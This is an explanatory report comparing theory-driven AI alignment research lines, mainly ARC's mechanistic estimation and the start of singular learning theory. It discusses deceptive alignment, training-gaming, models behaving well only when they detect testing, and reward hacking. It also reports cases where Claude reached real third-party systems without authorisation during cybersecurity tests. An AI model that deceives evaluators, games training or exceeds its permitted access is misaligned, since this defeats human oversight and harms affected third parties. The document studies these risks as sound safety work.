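# Five theory-driven approaches to AI alignment compared: ARC, singular learning theory, debate, Simplex and agent foundations

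## The problem the five lines share

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In most of this work, which is empirical, developers train a model, test how it behaves, and change the training if they dislike the results. Five lines of research try to give this practice a theoretical basis: the programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), singular learning theory, debate, the work of the research organisation Simplex, and agent foundations. Their mathematics has little in common, but they share a doubt about how far good behaviour in tests is evidence that a more capable system will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

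### How a model gets its behaviour

A neural network is a large arithmetical function. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers pick a loss, a formula that yields a high number when outputs are bad and a low one when they are good, and a procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. If w stands for all the weights together and L(w) for the average loss over the training data, each step replaces w by

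w − η∇L(w),

where the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. After a very large number of such steps the developers have a model. In later stages they usually add reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a person, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The loss measures a model's behaviour only on the training data. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the fact that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its design, the optimiser, the order of the data and much else. These biases, more than the training loss, determine what the model does on new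 inputs.

### Why tests give limited assurance

Developers use tests to find out which function training produced, but there is a limit to what testing can show, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests, drawn at random from the same mix of situations in which the model will be used, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% only when p is larger than about 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. That rate is excellent for spelling mistakes but may not be good enough for actions that nobody can undo.

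Real conditions are worse because the inputs during use differ from those in training or testing. Researchers call this distribution shift. The calculation above gives no bound once the mix of inputs has changed.

Designers can be mistaken about how their own test is set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude, the company's family of models, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. However one judges the models' conduct, actions meant for a simulation affected real third parties. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and a wider search of roughly 481 million found no others as severe.

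A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves only when it believes that nobody is testing it, and it can always tell, then the tests will never record any misbehaviour, however large n grows. Two hypotheses explain why a model might act like this. Under deceptive alignment, it behaves well in training and tests because doing so serves some other aim, such as getting deployed. Under training-gaming, it does whatever training is likely to reward, rather than what its designers intended, and it needs no ulterior plan to do so. In both cases it scores the same as a model that has taken on its designers' aims, so researchers cannot use the scores to distinguish them.

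Evaluation awareness has already complicated safety assessments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Part of METR's confidence came instead from the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. That record is real evidence, but only about the situations that came up in those weeks.

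Anthropic's next full assessment, its August *Risk Report* (2026), shows how a developer currently argues for safety. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training runs, an examination of the current models' training processes, and an alignment assessment. It lists several limitations, including that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous rating, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

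METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the rating in October. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

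A month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The low rating rests mainly on limited capability, so its main support is weakening as capability grows, and evaluators are finding it harder to tell how much of that support is left.

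None of this implies that today's models behave badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. At the end of 2026, developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

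### Generalisation and oversight

The worry raises two questions. The first, generalisation, is whether a model that behaved well in training will keep doing so in situations that training did not include. The second, oversight, is whether the training signal was right to begin with, when whoever provides it is less capable than the model.

Scoring a model's work correctly and making sure it behaves the same way in new situations are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and has engineers score the results. Even if the engineers never make a mistake, the model may act differently once it holds the passwords to a live system, because no training task ever gave it any. If everything the model learned does carry over perfectly to new situations, but the engineers missed certain flaws, then it learned to write code that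 engineers approve of and will keep doing that.

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at AISI before co-founding the alignment nonprofit Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours about a generalisation failure he had seen at Google DeepMind. Around 2022 his team had a model called Sparrow, which they had trained mostly to answer factual questions and which was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on poetry as well, it remained inoffensive on factual questions but would write horribly racist poems. The interviewer objected that far more capable models would surely generalise better. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve as models do, but thought developers were relying on this too much. One anecdote about an old and weak model does not settle whether he is right, but it shows how training can work in the domain where it was applied and fail in another.

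Irving traces the disagreement to around 2018, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about it at OpenAI. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that if you train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will scale too. Irving expected a break in behaviour somewhere between human-level and superhuman systems, with no data from beyond that point to show how a model would act.

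The difficulty of oversight is less disputed. People already cannot reliably judge every answer, and judging gets harder as models improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, usually with help from other AI systems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all plan on some version of it, alongside close monitoring and training for good character. He thinks this combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

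The two problems are connected in practice. Resolution's founders say that studying how networks learn can reveal knobs, the points where an intervention would change a model's behaviour most, and that scalable oversight is a way to find the right settings. A developer can also keep training a model on new situations as they arise, which reduces the distribution shift, but someone has to judge the new behaviour correctly. Even then, as AISI notes, this bounds average performance, so individual errors can still occur.

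A worst-case guarantee holds for every instance, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution of instances and so allows exceptions. Some debate protocols, for example, guarantee honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a million decisions could include a thousand dishonest ones. A company can accept that if the errors are minor and scattered, but not if a single error would be catastrophic or if an attacker (or the model) can seek out the exceptions.

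### What makes a line theory-driven

In theory-driven work, as this report uses the term, researchers first define a formal object and state a conjecture or prove a theorem about it, then run experiments to test whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts. Most alignment work starts with a technique that seems to help, and researchers may later explain why.

Irving argues for starting with theory because experiments can only use systems that exist. When two current models argue back and forth, he said, the exchange falls apart after a couple of turns, while a superhuman system could presumably keep going for hundreds. Experiments on current models therefore can't test the long debates that matter. Researchers can already write a mathematical model of such debates, but a theorem about that model covers only the model. Resolution's founders concede that their theories will be toy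 versions of the real thing, and that experiments will have something to add even after a formal proof. They hope to prove asymptotic guarantees, meaning that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Such results exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to prove them for networks outright. They would instead make assumptions about the training process and then try to bring practice closer to those assumptions.

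Each of the five lines has its own object and its own hoped-for payoff:

- ARC works on mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights rather than extrapolated from sampled outputs, and wants to use them to foresee where a model will go wrong and to train it not to.
- Singular learning theory studies the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights, in the hope of telling developers which data and which moments in training produce which behaviour.
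- Debate sets two AI systems to argue before a weaker judge, and its theorists look for rules under which honesty is the winning strategy, so that the judge's verdict can safely serve as a training signal.
- Simplex begins with belief states, an ideal predictor's probabilities over the hidden states of whatever produces its data, and looks for them inside networks, so that researchers know in advance what structure to expect there.
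- Agent foundations seeks exact definitions of an agent, a goal and a concept, without which it is hard to state what an aligned system would be, let alone check for one.

Of the five, only debate directly targets oversight. ARC, singular learning theory and Simplex mainly concern generalisation, although ARC also hopes to use its explanations to build better losses. Agent foundations studies what sort of thing a goal is, which is a more basic question than whether a goal generalises.

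### Who works on them

The field is small, and it reorganised in 2026. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned as executive director and planned to spend most of the following six months on its research agenda. Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

In June, researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, the main group applying singular learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution, initially called Sequent. Irving co-founded it and is its chief scientist. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory. The founders plan a large office in Berkeley and a staff of 40 to 80 within two years. The merger puts much of the work on debate and on singular learning theory in one organization.

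ARC remains a separate organisation, as does Simplex, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded in 2024. Agent foundations has no comparable central organisation. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on what makes a concept natural, and Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents.

The lines overlap. Christiano, the head of ARC, also proposed debate, a rival line, with Irving and Amodei in 2018. AISI's agenda lists questions from both Kosoy's work and singular learning theory, and suggests using one of that theory's tools to find training data that would bring out a model's bad behaviour. Resolution lists ARC's subject, Simplex's mathematics and agent foundations among the areas it wants to pursue or share with others.

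## ARC: predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

The mechanistic estimates ARC wants would not require any recorded misbehaviour, so they might work even on a model that can tell when it is being tested. ARC can already calculate the average output of certain networks with random weights, but it cannot yet do so competitively for a trained network with 432 weights. The programme's value for safety depends on making these estimates competitive for trained networks.

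### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

The programme grew out of a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by carrying out plans too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners see only a camera feed. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI's internal predictions might include the theft even though the feed looked normal. The owners want to train the AI to report what it predicted, but they can reward only answers they can check. In all those cases, an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the feed would believe.

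One approach is to ask why the feed shows a diamond. Usually this is because the diamond is there. If researchers had an explanation of the usual case that a computer could apply, they could flag any case where something else produced the same picture. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a formal account of what an explanation is. Proof is too strict a standard, because nobody expects to prove theorems about what a large network does with ordinary text.

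Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed something weaker in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a frequency of about 1/(ln N)². This estimate needs a correction because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. The corrected argument is not a proof, but it predicts infinitely many twin primes and roughly how many to expect below a given large number.

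ARC is betting that such a correction is always available. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives his own view of the agenda, ARC's Mike Winer describes this idea as the no-coincidence principle. It holds that if a system behaves in a way that a simple estimate makes extremely unlikely, there is some structural reason for it. The simple estimate may well be wrong, but the principle implies that a better argument then exists that accounts for the failure.

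### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no standard for when a heuristic estimate was good enough. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted the standard that an estimate should beat random sampling, which means drawing inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explained that these events matter because a failure that almost never happens on today's inputs can become much more likely under distribution shift. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

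Knowledge of structure can help enormously here, as a simple example from ARC illustrates. Suppose a program inspects a model's outputs and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Somebody studies the program and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent over the inputs in question, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of catastrophe is then

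10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Using the structure, about 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate, a million for each condition, whereas it would otherwise take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe. But this works only if the conditions are independent. If the three had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

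Real networks will have far messier structure than this, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. The description, which ARC calls "advice" and writes as π, could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, provided an algorithm can use it.

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is a conjecture about what an estimator could do with good advice. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The network takes a context c and an input x, both strings of bits, and returns a number. The estimator G has to work out the average of M_θ(c, x) over all inputs x. ARC conjectures that every architecture has such an estimator, and that for every setting of the weights there is advice, no longer than a constant multiple of θ, with which G meets three conditions at every tolerance ε:

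- It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so G gets the same computing time as a sampler and has to be at least as accurate.

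ARC added the context because its first attempt at the statement was trivially true. In that version, G had to give only a single average, and the advice could contain that answer for G to copy. Now G must answer a question drawn at random from a set that can be exponentially large. Advice of limited length cannot list all the answers, so it has to contain information about the network that helps answer many questions.

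The main statement is only that good advice exists, which is no use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes details such as the initial weights and the order of the data, into a trained network. An explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into advice and may take at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts. In practice, E would run alongside training and record structure as gradient descent builds it. If E took exactly as long as T, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. E may have to observe training because it might be hard to work out what the finished weights do, as it can be with an obfuscated program.

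G uses the advice without checking it. ARC has considered a version in which G could check the advice, but that would multiply the running time by the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of the third condition, but one of its examples gives the idea. Suppose a rough argument predicts that a network's average output over all n-bit inputs is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns

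100/2ⁿ,

because it adds in the hundred ones it has found and keeps the old estimate of 0 for everything else. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

This looks perverse, and it is very wrong if the network really does return 1 on every input. ARC's answer is that there should then be a short explanation of why the output is always 1, which the estimator may use once it appears in the advice. But the estimator may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. That assumption fails under deceptive alignment, so an estimator that doesn't rely on it should not be misled by good behaviour in tests.

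Winer applies the same ban to a network's components. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator cannot rely on that correlation holding in general. The estimator may use randomness to choose which parts to examine closely, as long as it does not extrapolate from them to the rest.

It isn't obvious that an estimator with this handicap could match sampling, but ARC thinks it could, for roughly the following reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap of that size cannot be chance, so something about the circuit must produce it. Perhaps several of its parts reuse the same inputs, in which case the advice can describe the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit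 happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. That percentage has no further explanation, but the estimator can find it by checking all 1,024 combinations.

If it has time to check only 512 of them, it can guess half for the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a modest improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

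For rare catastrophes, that hope matters more than the conjecture. An event of probability p has a variance of about p, so the MSP permits a typical error of ε√p. If p is 10⁻¹⁸ and the computing budget is worth a million samples, then ε is 0.001 and the permitted error is 10⁻¹², a million times p. An estimator could therefore satisfy the MSP without giving a developer any information about the catastrophe. The MSP also guarantees accuracy only on average, over random contexts and (in the second version) over training runs.

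### Cumulant propagation through one layer

ARC's best results so far come from cumulant propagation, a method from the 2022 paper on independence. Cumulants are summary statistics of a set of random quantities. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure skew, including three-way dependence between different quantities. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and works out those of each layer in turn, without following any particular input through the network.

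Consider a network in which every layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's n inputs are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Multiplication by the weight matrix W is easy to handle exactly. If the incoming quantities have mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, the products z = Wx have mean Wm and covariance WΣWᵀ, and third-order cumulants transform the same way with three copies of W. In the first layer, z is still exactly Gaussian. If the weights are random with variance 2/n, a standard choice for initialising ReLU networks, each component of z has variance of about 2.

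Next comes the ReLU. For a Gaussian z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write Φ for the standard normal distribution function and φ for its density. Then

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ).

In the first layer, μ is 0 and σ² is about 2. This gives a mean of 1/√π ≈ 0.56 and a mean square of 1, so the variance is about 0.68.

The neurons also depend on one another. If two of them have mean 0 before the ReLU and correlation cos θ, then

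E[ReLU(z₁)ReLU(z₂)] = σ₁σ₂(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/2π,

and subtracting the product of their means leaves the covariance. When the means are not zero the formulas are longer, but the principle is the same.

After the ReLU the distribution is no longer Gaussian, since half of each first-layer neuron's outputs are exactly zero. The sums that enter the next ReLU are therefore slightly skewed. A small third cumulant κ₃ changes the mean after that ReLU by approximately

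−κ₃μφ(μ/σ)/(6σ³).

For a neuron in the second layer with μ = σ = 1 and κ₃ = 0.3, the Gaussian formula gives a mean output of 1.083, and the correction lowers this to 1.071. The algorithm makes similar corrections to the covariances and the third cumulants, passes all of them to the next layer, and reads off the mean at the end.

The error comes from leaving out higher-order cumulants. A layer of width n has about n² second-order cumulants and n³ third-order ones, which for a width of 256 means 65,536 and nearly 17 million. In ARC's 2025 sketch of the method, a larger computing budget makes it possible to include higher orders. Leaving them out works well in a wide random network because each sum combines many weakly related terms, which makes it nearly Gaussian.

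### Random networks, shallow and deep

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, 2026) develops this into algorithms for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain kind of network just described. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the best of the new algorithms takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The theorem holds for a fixed depth and for error targets ε² that shrink at least as fast as 1/n². It establishes that the algorithm is faster once a network is wide enough, but does not specify the width required.

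ARC therefore also tested the algorithms experimentally. On networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, they beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

The advantage was even larger for rare events. If an event happens much less than once in N cases, N samples will usually not include it. With about the same amount of computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

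ARC also tried using its estimates to train a network. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs on many inputs. ARC instead used the weights of two networks of different widths to estimate the expected difference between their outputs, then reduced that estimate by gradient descent. This mechanistic distillation did not outperform ordinary training, but it showed that a developer can optimise a network against a mechanistic estimate.

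All of these results concern shallow networks. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows, and in May 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better ones. Contestants submitted programs that estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer of a random ReLU network. AIcrowd's published scoring rule gave each program a fixed budget of arithmetic and allowed any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

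The results of Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, did not support this. The best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes how ARC's own third-order method got worse with depth. One contestant found that its gain fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the method was also unstable. Its error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of depth. The contestant attributed this to the way means propagate. Each layer passes on its approximation error at nearly full strength, so small errors accumulate over 32 layers. Moving to fourth order did not help, because the calculation ran out of memory.

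Some contestants improved the mechanistic approach, but it remained less accurate than sampling. One team found a more efficient way to represent fourth-order information and cut the third-order method's error by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a good sampling design. The same team did better with a hybrid that sampled for the main estimate and corrected it with a mechanistic calculation at the ninth layer. The correction reduced the final error by about 18%.

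The census covers only methods that contestants published, and many of the higher scorers published nothing. Two entries with implausibly small errors disappeared from the top of the public leaderboard after a final rescoring, and by mid-August nobody had publicly explained how the new leader worked. Sampling therefore led among the known methods, but this is weaker evidence than a full account of the leaderboard would provide.

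Width matters as well as depth. Another contestant compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling across a range of widths and depths. Sampling caught up with the analytic method at less than 24 layers when the width was 64, but took at least 48 layers when the width was 1,024. Networks of the Phase 1 shape were close to the point where the two methods perform equally well.

For Phase 2 the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* (2026) describes a third-order method that scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on networks of this shape. 504aldo, a one-person team who ranked around tenth in September, had Claude write all the code. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so most of the work went into reducing this. 504aldo fitted some of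 the method's constants to eight public example networks, so the method is not a pure deduction from the weights.

These scores come from the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes depend on a private re-run on new networks. But the contrast between the phases is much too large to be noise, and it agrees with the theory, which predicts an advantage for wide networks of a fixed depth. Large language models are both wide and deep, so we can't infer from either phase which method would win on a random network of that shape. Language models are also trained rather than random, which is a much bigger obstacle.

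### Why trained networks are harder

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained to perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest network the paper describes in detail has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to pick the smaller. ARC's researchers found that the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and that within each wedge the network computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. The answer is always right in four wedges and right except in a thin sliver in the other two, where the two weightings match only to about one part in 2,048. This gives a predicted error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

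To decide whether they had fully understood the network, the researchers used a method ARC calls surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts behind an explanation are. The signs and sizes of the weights contributed 14 bits, comparing the weightings in four of the wedges added 4, and the near-equality in the other two added about 22. An explanation counts as complete if the total is no more than the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the weights, and about 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

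The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The next network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers identified the role of 5 of its 16 hidden neurons. Some track the largest number so far, and others the largest with one entry left out. This understanding was enough to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but not to estimate the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the errors in the researchers' approximations add up. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough, and it has posed the problem as a challenge to other researchers.

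The random networks in Phase 2 of the contest had 16.8 million weights, so size alone does not make these methods fail. Cumulant propagation can ignore most high-order cumulants in a random network because nothing has made any of them large. Training may make particular ones large if that lowers the loss, and an algorithm that drops them then becomes inaccurate. ARC expects that the algorithm will need advice on which high-order terms to track, and that this advice will need an update after every gradient step.

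ARC has made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer of weights is trained. In this case, the advice describes a polynomial that approximates the network, but ARC still needs an efficient way to sum a large number of terms. The advice could instead specify a more structured distribution, under which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC could then treat the trained network as an average one, which is the kind it can handle, although it does not think this idea works quite as stated.

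### From an estimate to a safer model

If ARC solved these problems, a developer would use the result during training. Winer describes the intended pipeline, in which software monitors training, detects structure as it forms and turns it into advice. The estimator combines this advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophe. Gradient descent then lowers that estimate along with the ordinary loss.

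ARC calls this mechanistic training. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare dangerous event, in which case the model doesn't learn to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could include the event's contribution to the loss before the event ever happens. The developer could also search for input distributions that raise the estimated risk and train the model on those.

The plan assumes that adequate advice always exists (the MSP) and that researchers can find it by starting with a random network and updating the advice as training goes on. ARC compares this process to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. The 2026 paper covers part of the base case, for wide networks of fixed depth. There is very little evidence for or against the inductive step. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding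 structure and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined several obstacles to finding explanations, estimating low probabilities and mechanistic anomaly detection in a sequence of posts that ARC introduced on its blog. Winer points out that the posts appeared before most of the work on the MSP and leave out much of what ARC now considers central. This is a fair objection on low probabilities, since ARC has since produced working algorithms for random networks. It is a weaker response to the other two concerns, which Winer's own account treats as unsolved.

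ARC's scheme could fail even with a perfect estimator, because it relies on another AI system to judge whether an output is catastrophic, and a model smarter than the judge could fool it. ARC has also spent little time on what to align a model to.

The MSP assumes that inputs come from a known distribution that is easy to sample, such as random bits, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real data, such as the questions people will ask a chatbot. Winer thinks that researchers may learn about the world from samples as long as they do not learn about the model that way. For example, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, researchers could estimate the mean from examples and then calculate the model's average output over that distribution from its weights. He argues that the model needs stricter treatment because gradient descent has shaped it to look good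 to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. The approach still needs a prior description of the possible input distributions, and ARC has spent very little time on finding one for realistic data.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea that came out of the diamond problem, is further off. Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. But nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer cannot say how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC can. He says ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to understand why models achieve a low loss.

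## Singular learning theory: how data and the shape of the loss determine what is learned

ARC starts with a finished network and tries to work out what its weights do. Singular learning theory (SLT) deals with the training that comes before, and tries to explain why it arrives at one set of weights when many others would fit the data equally well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics, and Timaeus began applying it to alignment in October 2023. Researchers at Timaeus hope that developers will be able to choose training data so that a network forms the internal structure they want. The researchers have done this in very small models and, for a fairly simple bias, in a model with 9 billion weights. However, a test from November 2026 casts doubt on how well their main measurement works in large networks.

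### Why neural networks are singular

Many different settings of a network's weights give exactly the same function. If you double the weights coming into a ReLU neuron and halve the ones going out, the network's outputs do not change. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value. Researchers call this degeneracy.

Classical statistics covers regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has an inverse. This matrix describes how much the predictions change when the weights move slightly in each direction. If the predictions stay the same when the weights move in some direction, that direction is called degenerate, the matrix has no inverse, and the model is singular.

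The classical theory needs that inverse to describe the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model is close to a bell curve around a single best setting, and the inverse gives the curve's width in each direction. In a neural network, the best settings form curves and surfaces that can cross one another, so a bell curve is not a good approximation of the posterior.

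The classical forecast of performance on new data fails too. Here the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a regular model with d weights and n training examples, the expected loss on new data is about d/(2n) above the best the model could achieve. For a network with a million weights that learns to sort images into ten classes from 50,000 examples, the formula gives an excess loss of 10, although guessing at random gives a total loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The formula applies only when there are many more examples than weights, so it cannot explain why networks like this one work well in practice. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) attributes their performance to degeneracy.

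### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaced d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which depends on the shape of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like

ε^λ.

With a single weight, this is easy to compute. If the loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the two widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter valley contains ten times as many good settings.

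When several weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to λ add up. A model with d quadratic directions has λ = d/2, as in the classical theory, and a direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. If the loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as in (u + v)², then λ is 1/2 rather than 1. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a general version of this for certain points of polynomial networks, where λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the network's symmetries.

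A lower λ means a simpler solution. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance ε halves. This is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so researchers use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one local minimum. Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for a few simple model classes, such as deep linear networks. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds.

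### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner gives each region of weight space a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For a small region around a local minimum, Watanabe showed that

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms,

where L is the average training loss at the minimum and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The first term rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity but grows only with the logarithm of n. Between two solutions with equal loss, the learner prefers the one with the lower λ.

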